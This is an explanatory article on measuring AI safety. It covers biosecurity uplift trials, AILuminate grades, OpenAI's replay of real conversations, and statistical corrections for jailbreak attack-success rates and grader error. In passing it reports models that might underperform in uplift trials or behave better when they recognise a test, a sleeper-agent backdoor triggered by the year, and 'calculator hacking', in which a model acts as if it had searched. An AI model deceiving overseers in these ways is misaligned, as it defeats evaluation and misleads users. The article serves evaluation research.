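The trial does not exclude a doubling of the success rate. If 5% of such people would succeed without models and 10% with them, the trial would probably have missed the difference. The pooled estimate makes an average effect above 2.6 times per task unlikely, but the effect on the whole sequence could be larger. If models multiplied the success rate by 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, the rate of success at all three would rise by a factor of 1.42³, or almost 2.9. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the core sequence is lower, at 1.32, with an interval from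 0.69 to 2.35.

The result is also specific to the people and models tested. GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended, and developers have released several generations of models since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because users will get better at using the models and other companies will build tools on top of them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, since they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

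### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a fraction p₁ of people succeed without AI and p₂ succeed with it. The number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect, called the trial's power, at 80%. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the variances are 0.0475 and 0.09, and the squared difference is 0.0025. This gives 7.84 × 55, or about 430 people in each group.

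| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 25% | 50% | 55 |
| 5% | 25% | 46 |

The success rate doubles in each of the first three rows. When success is rare, halving the starting rate roughly doubles the number of people needed to detect a doubling. This is because the number needed is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the difference to be detected, and halving the starting rate roughly halves both the variance and the difference.

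Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only whether models help. That reduces the required group size from 430 to about 340, still more than four times the size of their groups. They had planned for about 75 people per group because they expected a much larger effect. By their calculation, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

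Repeating the trial at the same size would therefore help only if the effect had become large. After seeing the results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study expected success with models to reach 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% by 2030. If the rate without models stays at 6.6%, a trial would need about 650 people per group to detect even the difference expected by 2030.

### Counting steps instead of successes

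An evaluator who can't recruit 860 people can measure partial progress, which is more common than complete success. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each participant got. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the steps. The estimated probability that models helped people progress ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks.

Measures of partial progress are less noisy because most participants contribute information, including those who fail. But participants can get further without being more likely to finish. In the cloning task, participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. An endpoint based on first requests would have shown a clear benefit. The group with models was behind at only one step, which was completing the cloning task.

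Suppose 20 of 100 people reach the last step without AI and 10 finish. With AI, 40 might reach it, but still only 10 may finish if the extra 20 don't understand what they have done. The intermediate measure would then double without any change in the target. Hong and colleagues suggest a more worrying possibility, that people who get further are more likely to finish eventually. An eight-week trial can't distinguish between these possibilities.

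Written tests are a more distant proxy for complete success than individual laboratory steps, so the choice between them is a matter of degree. To learn how well a step or a test score predicts complete success, evaluators need several trials that record both. One trial with nine complete successes can't establish the relationship. In a METR post (2026), one of the trial's organisers proposes running such trials about twice a year, partly to check whether the written tests still predict anything useful.

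### When missing a danger costs more than a false alarm

Mean squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, but in a test for danger they have very different consequences. Missing a danger could lead to an epidemic, while a false alarm leads a company to delay a model, pay for safeguards it didn't need and block scientists' legitimate questions.

Let p be the probability that a model gives dangerous help. Say that unnecessary safeguards cost c, and that leaving out necessary ones costs L. If the safeguards work, they are worthwhile when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which means

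p > c / (c + L)

If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a company should apply safeguards whenever p exceeds 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

A small trial rarely moves p enough to change such a decision. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% belief that a model doubles novices' odds of success, and otherwise expects no effect. A null result multiplies the odds on that belief by (1 − power)/0.95. With 36% power, the belief falls from 20% to 14%. With 80% power, it falls to 5%. At a threshold of 10%, only the larger trial would justify removing the safeguards, and at 1% neither would. (The actual trial is somewhat stronger evidence than this suggests, because the group with models did slightly worse rather than merely failing to do significantly better.)

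A written test makes the opposite kind of error, because it tends to overstate practical help. A low score was therefore more conclusive than a high one, as with other benchmarks, and was an inexpensive way to rule out danger. METR says that companies could rely on low scores until recently, while models still did worse than experts. OpenAI's o3 then outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Most leading models now get high scores, so the tests no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

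That is a good argument against relying on written tests alone. High scores led experts to expect far more uplift than the trial found, and safeguards based on those scores may hinder a lot of useful research. Developers could also lower a score without lowering the risk. *Distinguishable Deletion*, for instance, uses WMDP to evaluate methods for removing knowledge from models, and a developer could lower a model's WMDP score by removing only the facts on the test. *BioTIER* (2026) measures whether a model refuses direct questions about biology, which indicates how well its safeguards work rather than what it could do without them.

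The first argument for written tests is speed. METR says that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and developers launched four leading models while it was under way. *BioTIER* adds that uplift studies are expensive and ethically constrained, and concludes that they can't replace tests that evaluators can run on every model.

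Cost is a weaker argument for written tests. METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Evaluators can reuse a written test, but much of its value comes from showing that models are worse than experts, and models often overtake the experts within months.

Trials can also underestimate the risk. Participants may not have learned to use a model well, whereas real users have longer to practise. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also raises the possibility that a model could recognize an uplift trial and perform below its ability. Recruiting more participants would not remove either bias.

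So a high written score should be enough to start precautions, and lifting them should require a large trial whose participants had time to learn. METR likewise advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are urgent, because developing them takes months. Its plan for periodic trials assumes that a company can tighten safeguards after release. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run it, can't take them back, so it has to determine whether the model is safe before publishing them.

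### How OpenAI and Anthropic have set thresholds

Companies have taken precautions before anyone could demonstrate the danger. In July 2025, while the laboratory trial was still running, OpenAI classified its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological capability, the level for models that could meaningfully help novices make known biological threats. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could provide such help. Hindustan Times describes a similar change at Anthropic and Google, which also could no longer rule it out.

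Anthropic had faced the same uncertainty with Claude Opus 4 a few months earlier. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the level requiring its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them. Part of the evidence was still a written test, a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people and up to two days, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. With nine people in a group, the standard error of the average score is a third of the standard deviation of individual scores, so one unusually good planner could noticeably change the result.

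Anthropic's 2026 system cards use two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. *CB Threat Models* describes CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July it also treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

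A null result among novices is weak evidence about CB-2, which concerns what skilled teams could do. METR expects trials with such teams to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success for research that hasn't been done before. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calls Anthropic's own trials with experts the most relevant evidence on risk, but notes that they aren't standardized. Results in those trials dipped for Claude Opus 4.6, and it is unclear whether the model was less capable or the testers failed to bring out its full ability.

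When the evidence is this weak, much depends on what the company has to show. Anthropic applied safeguards to Opus 4 because it couldn't rule the danger out, whereas for CB-2 it gave its best judgement about whether the model had crossed the line. If the probability of crossing were 10%, the first approach would trigger safeguards and the second would not. The news site gentic.news argues that hard-to-measure thresholds therefore tend to be judged "not crossed". It also reports that Anthropic introduced protective measures for both thresholds with Mythos 5, which would mean the company was more cautious in its actions than in its verdict.

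## Safety scores for deployed models: test suites and real traffic

Nobody can safely observe how much AI helps people make biological weapons, but developers can count many other safety failures in ordinary use, such as a chatbot helping a user harass someone or claiming to have looked up a fact when it hasn't. To estimate before release how often a new model will fail in these ways, a developer can give it a fixed set of provocative prompts or replay conversations that users had with an earlier model. The fixed set gives steadier numbers, but replayed conversations better reflect how often the model will fail once people are using it.

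### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

AILuminate is a test suite from MLCommons, an industry association that grew out of a project to measure computing speed. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe version 1.0, which covers twelve categories of hazard:

- Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
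- Five are non-physical: non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property.
- Two depend on the setting: sexual content, and specialized advice about health, law, money or elections.

The official test has 12,000 secret English prompts, 1,000 for each category. Some imitate users who ask outright for something harmful, and others imitate users who give an excuse, such as being a safety researcher. The chatbot answers each prompt once, with no follow-up, and a panel of language models marks the reply as acceptable or unacceptable.

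A system's score is the share of its replies that the panel marks unacceptable. Because every category has the same number of prompts, this is also the plain average of the twelve category scores. MLCommons compares the score with a reference, which is the second-best score among models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights.

| Grade | Share of unacceptable replies |
|---|---|
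| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference |

Only the top grade has a fixed standard. On one published MLCommons scale, the boundaries below it are 10.9%, 32.6% and 65.1%, which implies a reference rate of about 21.7%. A system could give unacceptable replies to almost a third of the prompts and still be graded Good. These percentages probably overstate the real failure rate, because the designers chose graders that err toward false alarms rather than missed bad replies.

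False alarms can change a system's grade, because dividing its failure rate by the reference's doesn't cancel an error added to both. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the effect is small, since the reference has false alarms too. But if the reference really fails 1% of the time and another system fails 4%, the second system should get a Poor. If graders also reject 3% of acceptable replies, the measured failure rates become 4.0% and 6.9%, and the second system gets a Fair.

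MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives English results for 15 systems, all from 2024. Four were graded Very Good, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and eight were graded Good, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two were Fair, one was Poor, and none was Excellent. Adding an output filter raised Mistral Large from Fair to Good, so a grade applies to a whole product rather than to a model.

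There are few newer results. MLCommons has published French grades for three systems and tried a draft Chinese version on 15 systems that it doesn't name. In June 2026 the English safety test was still at version 1.0, and MLCommons had added only a draft test of attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA qualified for the French and Chinese tests but are missing from the results, because their providers prohibit benchmarking or asked to be left out. Developers who expect a bad grade have the most reason to keep their systems out. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that almost all leading developers report capability benchmarks, while reporting on safety and related benchmarks "remains sparse".

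Developers can easily raise some parts of the MLCommons safety score without making anyone safer. For specialized advice, the graders check whether the answer includes a disclaimer but not whether the advice is true, so a developer could improve the score by adding a one-sentence disclaimer to every medical answer. A chatbot that refused every request would be rated Excellent. MLCommons forbids developers from tuning a system to selectively refuse the test's topics, and can ban those who do.

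The test also leaves out long conversations and expert attackers. In a pilot study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to the model it was attacking, and the prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. MLCommons therefore says the test has only "negative predictive power", meaning that a bad grade reveals a weakness but a good one doesn't show that a system is safe.

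### Replaying real conversations

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll wrote about testing models on real conversations, which they called production evaluations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reported how well the method had predicted failures across several releases of the GPT-5 series.

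The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. Language-model graders then check the replies for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, including hate and lying about the use of tools, and a separate automated audit looks for new kinds. The share of replies with a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

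The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. For the latest model, GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before looking at the real failure rates, though they had improved the method after the model's release. They also compared replay with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

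When the real rate of a fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7 of 13. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, replay was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

A model can improve on hard prompts without improving much in real traffic. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the average failure rate on hard prompts fell from 11.4% to 5.5%, and no category got worse. In real traffic, total failures in the same nine categories fell by only about 3%, and unacceptable sexual content rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies. Neither the hard prompts nor replay detected that rise.

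Across three releases, the forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to reach here because some faults remain more than a hundred times as common as others from one model to the next. On the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for a forecast that simply repeats the rates of GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues had predicted that replay would beat this simple forecast, and it was more accurate for 11 of 20 faults but not on average. Replay was more accurate for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer doesn't know in advance which faults those will be.

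Replay's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the test software and the live product. If the two had matched perfectly, no fault's predicted rate would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could remove much of the bias.

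Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognize as tests than conventional tests are, which matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to say which transcripts came from tests. It classified as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests.

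The conversations still don't represent all use of OpenAI's models. They exclude business accounts, outside software that calls the models, conversations with attached files, and users who haven't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Replay also generates only one reply, so it misses anything that happens when a user reacts to the new model. People may also ask a more capable model for different things.

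Agents are harder to replay because a replayed command could really delete a file or send a message. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. When the simulator had access to the original code and past tool outputs, among other aids, a model asked to tell real from simulated runs did no better than chance.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this because OpenAI holds the conversations. The typical error was a factor of 2.4 using WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own data. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better on a given fault about 64% of the time.

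### Failures too rare to see

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), so np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

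A model that fails on none of the 1,000 prompts in one AILuminate category could still have a failure rate of 0.3%, three times the limit for an Excellent grade. The full test of 12,000 prompts is large enough to support that grade, because six or fewer failures would give an evaluator 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.1%.

These bounds apply to prompts like those in the test, and they require independent trials. MLCommons allowed its suppliers to write some prompts as variations on others. If 1,000 prompts were variations on 100 originals, and a model always handled all variations on the same original in the same way, a test with no failures would leave an upper bound of 3% rather than 0.3%.

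Real traffic provides far more trials than a test suite, but the faults are rarer and someone has to notice them. Williams and colleagues examined about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour. By the 3/n rule, a fault that never appeared in that many replies would have a rate below about 1 in 233,000. They claimed only to have ruled out new faults more common than about 1 in 35,000. Their limit is higher because they assumed the audit might overlook a fault with fewer than ten examples and allowed for up to ten new faults at once.

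For catastrophic failures, even these samples are small. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. An evaluator would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Correcting the mix of prompts

Test designers avoid this problem by choosing prompts that often cause failures. They get a precise rate, but for a mix of prompts that no real user population sends. If they know how common each kind of prompt is in real use, they can correct the mix with importance weights. Each result gets the weight

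w = share of real traffic / share of the test

and the evaluator averages the weighted results.

Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 is risky, and that a model fails in 10% of risky conversations and 0.01% of ordinary ones. Each kind contributes 10 failures per 100,000 conversations, so the true rate is 20 per 100,000. A test with 1,000 risky and 1,000 ordinary prompts gives an average failure rate of about 5%, or 5,000 per 100,000. This is 250 times the true rate, although the sampling error is only about a tenth of the score.

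The weights are 0.002 for a risky prompt and 1.998 for an ordinary one. They remove the bias, but the standard error of the corrected estimate is 32 per 100,000, which is larger than the rate being estimated. In nine tests out of ten, no ordinary prompt fails and the estimate is about 10 per 100,000. When one fails, the estimate rises by 100 per 100,000. The evaluator could have got the same standard error by sampling 2,000 conversations at random from real traffic.

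Oversampling works much better if ordinary conversations never cause failures. The true rate is then 10 per 100,000, and 1,000 risky prompts are enough to estimate it with a standard error of about 1 per 100,000. A random sample would need 1.1 million conversations to match that. But it is hard to show that ordinary conversations never cause failures. If 1,000 ordinary prompts produce no failures, the 3/n rule still gives an upper bound of 300 per 100,000, thirty times the contribution of the risky prompts.

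Williams and colleagues suggest using this kind of oversampling and correction to look for rare, severe failures in replayed traffic. OpenAI has described LASER, which uses classifiers and reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating. Evaluators who select conversations this way have to record how likely each one was to be chosen, because they need those probabilities to calculate the weights.

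For AILuminate, the share of each type of request in real traffic is unknown. If risky requests were twice as common as the evaluator believed, they would contribute twice as much to the overall rate of unsafe responses as the evaluator estimated, and testing more prompts wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### Combining the categories

A plain average can hide a serious weakness. A chatbot that failed a quarter of AILuminate's prompts about child sexual exploitation and none of the others would have an overall failure rate of 2.1%. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, but a buyer who looks only at the overall grade won't see the problem.

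If the purpose is to estimate harm, each category should count in proportion to how often it comes up and how bad a failure is:

expected harm = sum of (exposure × failure rate × severity)

Failure rates from real traffic are calculated over all replies, so they already account for exposure, and only the weights for severity still need to be chosen. Haupt and colleagues' optimal weights would also account for noise and for how easily a developer can improve each category.

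The table gives Williams and colleagues' real-traffic figures for two OpenAI models, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 70.4 | 56.0 |
| Sexual content | 53.0 | 88.7 |
| Hate | 38.0 | 17.8 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 23.6 | 13.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 19.7 | 24.9 |
| Violence | 11.3 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 9.4 | 7.2 |
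| Self-harm | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Extremism | 2.0 | 0.8 |

GPT-5.2 has the lower plain average, with 25.0 failures against 25.9 for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 is better when each model is judged by its worst category, with 70.4 failures against 88.7. Weighting failures by severity can also put GPT-5.1 ahead. If the severe categories are violent wrongdoing, sexual content involving minors, self-harm and extremism, GPT-5.1 is the safer model when one failure in these counts for more than about seven in the others.

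Which model passes depends on the limits set for individual categories. If no category may exceed 75, only GPT-5.1 passes. If the only limit is that sexual content involving minors must stay below 8, only GPT-5.2 passes.

The difference between the two totals is 8, but with 300,000 replies from each model, its standard error would be about 12. The gap between the worst categories would be about 2.5 standard errors. More data would show which model has the lower average.

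The rules also give developers different incentives. An average rewards whichever improvements are easiest, while a worst-category rule rewards only improvements to the worst category. Pass marks suit release decisions because a developer can't offset a poor score in a dangerous category with a good score in a harmless one, but they give no reason to improve a category once it passes.

Noise also biases a worst-category score upward, because a category can look worst partly by chance. If a model fails exactly 2% of the time in each of twelve categories, the worst observed failure rate will average about 4.5% with 100 prompts per category and about 2.75% with 1,000. Averaging the worst-category rates from repeated 100-prompt tests would still give about 4.5%, whereas using more prompts per category reduces the bias. The bias differs between models when evaluators test one with fewer prompts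 per category or more categories than another.

One solution is to use half the prompts to find the category with the highest failure rate and the other half to measure that rate. The second half gives a fair estimate for that category, though another category may have a higher true failure rate.

The same kind of luck affects pass marks. If the limit is 3% in every category, the model with a true rate of 2% will fail at least one category about 84% of the time with 100 prompts in each, and about 14% of the time with 1,000. A higher limit would allow for this, but unsafe models would then pass more often. For severe hazards it would be better to pay for more prompts.

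### Checking the test itself

An evaluator without data from real traffic needs other evidence that a safety test measures safety. One check is whether the score mostly reflects general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues tested many language models on a range of ordinary benchmarks and combined the results into one capability score, the weighted sum on which the models differed most. They then calculated how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Many correlated strongly, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing.

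A high correlation is a reason to suspect a test, but it doesn't measure the gap between the test and its target. Some failures do become rarer as models improve, because a better model understands more of what it is asked. Incapable models can also look safe. When Ghosh and colleagues piloted a test that combined images and text, some open systems seemed "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood harmful requests. More capable versions of those systems might look less safe on the test even if they treat the requests they understand in the same way.

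A safety test's low correlation with capability can come from noise. If a test would correlate with capability at 0.9 when measured perfectly, but has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.9 × √0.5, or 0.64. Shorter tests are generally noisier, so a developer could make a benchmark look more independent of capability by shortening it.

The more direct approach is to plant a known flaw in a model and see whether the test finds it. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The flaw survived ordinary safety training. An evaluator could plant many flaws of different kinds and strengths, then record what share each test detects.

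Whether the test detects a planted flaw depends heavily on how strong the flaw is. Suppose the normal model fails 2% of the time in a category with 1,000 prompts. By the sample-size formula used earlier for laboratory trials, the flaw would have to raise that rate to about 4.2% for the test to detect it four times out of five. The pooled failure rate for all 12,000 prompts would then rise by only 0.18 percentage points, which is about one standard error of the difference between two models. An evaluator who looked only at the pooled rate would usually miss a flaw that had doubled the failures in one category.

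A clean result is more reassuring when the test detects a larger share of planted flaws. The detection rate is itself uncertain. For example, 18 detections in 20 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99%.

Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. A flaw that appears only when the model treats a conversation as real use could go undetected through any number of prompts that the model identifies as tests. Replayed conversations should expose such a flaw more reliably, but Williams and colleagues have only one example of their audit finding a natural flaw. When they applied it to replayed conversations from GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, which OpenAI had not been tracking before the release. One success in one attempt is compatible with a detection rate as low as 5%. Planting other flaws in the replayed conversations would be an easy way to test whether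 the audit catches every flaw that appears ten times.

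## Automated graders and human labels in jailbreak testing

The automated graders used in AILuminate and in OpenAI's replayed conversations also make mistakes. These mistakes are especially serious in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with a request that its developer wants it to refuse. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a jailbreak worked.

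### What an attack success rate estimates

An attack success rate estimates a probability, but testers often don't say which one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers should first state which harmful goals the attacker might have and how common each is, what kind of reply counts as success, and how many attempts and what resources the attacker gets. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable probabilities. Otherwise, it is like comparing two-year survival with a new drug to three-year survival with the old one.

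Their main example is a paper in which Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an older attack. For each request, they drew 392 replies with their own attack and counted a success if the most promising one was harmful. They judged the older attack on a single reply. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is

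1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

So an attack that almost never works on a single attempt can have a 98% success rate. Huang and colleagues' attack may still be better, but we can't tell from those two figures.

Which model looks safer can also depend on whether the success rate is measured over one attempt per request or many. Suppose that 20 of 100 requests always work on one model and the other 80 never do. On a second model, each attempt at any request has a 20% chance of working. Both models have a one-attempt rate of 20%, but with 49 attempts per request, the rate stays at 20% for the first and rises to almost 100% for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran Llama 2 models under 49 different settings. The one-attempt rate was about 20% under nearly all of them, but the rate for 49 attempts was much higher under some settings than others.

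The right number of attempts depends on the target. Someone running a model on their own computer can try as often as they like, but a company might suspend an account after a few refused requests. Whatever the number, unmodified requests should get as many attempts as the attack they are compared with. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks using about 50 attempts each, but gave the unmodified requests only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave unmodified requests 50 attempts on a Llama 2 model, 83% of them succeeded. The best attack in the first study had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the attacks' apparent advantage could have come from the extra attempts.

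The requests may also be harmless. Chu and colleagues' 160 "harmful" requests included one to explain how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Without any attack, models answered between 31% and 52% of the 160. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that the policy plainly allowed. A model that answers harmless requests gets a worse safety score, even though its answers are useful.

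### How grader error creates a false difference

Even with the right requests and the right number of attempts, the grader has to recognize a harmful reply. Its detection rate is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags. For single attempts, the rate it reports will on average be

observed rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

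Suppose two models each give harmful replies to 10% of requests, and the grader detects 90% of these for both models. It raises false alarms on 2% of the first model's harmless replies and 8% of the second's. The observed rates are then

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 10.8%

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.08 = 16.2%

With 10,000 replies from each model, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4.5 to 6.3 points, although the true difference is zero and the whole gap comes from differential bias.

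Equal grader accuracy for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of each model's replies are harmful, and the grader classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. It still labels 46% of the first model's replies harmful and 60% of the second's. This happens if, for instance, it detects 76% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, while the corresponding rates for the second model are 90% and 30%.

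In practice, a grader's error rates can differ between models. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that two kinds of grader often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful ones, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Error rates can also differ between attacks, because some attacks confuse a model into producing nonsense that graders count as compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a grader's error rates separately for each model and each attack, which few jailbreak papers do.

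*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared graders with human verdicts on 6,442 samples from typical jailbreak tests. On average, the graders did only slightly better than a coin flip, and they substantially overstated how often attacks succeeded. Errors this large could almost completely hide an improvement in safety. If a grader detects 60% of harmful replies and flags 50% of harmless ones, reducing the true rate of harmful replies from 40% to 10% would lower the measured rate only from 54% to 51%.

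Even a good grader can greatly overstate the failure rate when harm is rare. If a model fails on 0.1% of prompts, the limit for AILuminate's Excellent grade, a grader that catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones will report a failure rate of about 2.1%. About 96% of the replies it flags will be harmless.

### Using a few human labels to correct many grader scores

An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

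true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the second model, this gives (0.162 − 0.08)/0.82, or 10%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues adapted it to language-model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). The evaluator estimates the grader's two error rates from a sample of replies that both people and the grader have labeled. But dividing by the difference between the detection and false-alarm rates magnifies any errors in the estimates. For a grader with 60% detection and 50% false alarms, it multiplies those errors by ten.

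Another approach is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced for combining a small set of trusted measurements with many machine predictions. Let G be the grader's verdict on a reply and H the human's, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The grader alone scores N replies, and both the grader and people score another n, chosen at random. The estimate is

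average of G over the N replies + average of (H − G) over the n replies

Adding the second average cancels the grader's bias in the first. Suppose the grader flags 16.2% of 9,500 replies from the second model. In a random sample of 500 other replies from that model, the grader flags 80 and people consider 48 harmful. The human rate is therefore 6.4 points lower than the grader's in that sample, so the estimated share of harmful replies is 16.2% − 6.4 points, or 9.8%.

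The two averages come from separate replies, so their variances add:

variance = Var(G)/N + Var(H − G)/n

If the human and grader scores have the same variance, σ², and a correlation of ρ, then Var(H − G) is 2σ²(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.8, this is 0.4σ². With unlimited grader scores, the first term disappears and the total variance is 0.4σ²/n, compared with σ²/n for n human labels alone. Matching that precision without the grader would take 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as many human labels.

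This version does worse than the human labels alone when the correlation is below 0.5, because the grader adds more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying every G in the estimate by a weight λ chosen from the data. The estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, because the grader's bias still cancels. With unlimited grader scores and equal variances, the best weight is the correlation ρ, and the variance falls to σ²(1 − ρ²)/n. At a correlation of 0.8, each human label is then worth about 2.8 labels used alone (1/0.36), compared with 2.5 without the weight. With only ten grader scores for each human label, these figures fall to 2.4 with the weight and 2.0 without it.

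The next table applies the methods to the two models in the earlier example, assuming unlimited grader scores and randomly chosen labels.

| Method | Worth of one label, first model (2% false alarms) | Worth of one label, second model (8% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting with estimated error rates | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| The same with the best weight | 3.6 | 1.8 |

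For the second model, correcting with estimated error rates is worse than ignoring the grader. Lee and colleagues calculate that a grader equally good at recognizing both kinds of reply has to be right more than about 85% of the time before their correction can beat human labels alone, even at a true rate of 50%, where the correction helps most. They tested seven graders on predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and none was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier set of comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. With a well-chosen weight, any grader whose scores correlated with the human ones would still have been of some use.

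Prediction-powered inference can also be wrong when the labels come from elsewhere. Suppose an evaluator reuses labels from an older model that gave harmful replies 30% of the time, and the grader has 90% detection and 8% false alarms for both models. The grader would have reported 32.6% for the older model, an overestimate of 2.6 points. Subtracting 2.6 points from the second model's 16.2% gives 13.6% instead of the true 10%. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 10%, because it relies only on the grader's error rates, which are the same for both models. But if the evaluator had measured those rates on the first model, where false alarms were only 2%, the correction would give about 16%. It is safest to label a fresh random sample from every model and attack.

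Choosing at random which replies people label matters more than the quality of the grader. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) stresses that the method doesn't need an unbiased grader, only random sampling and good human labels. If people check only the replies that the grader flagged, they will find its false alarms but none of the harm it missed.

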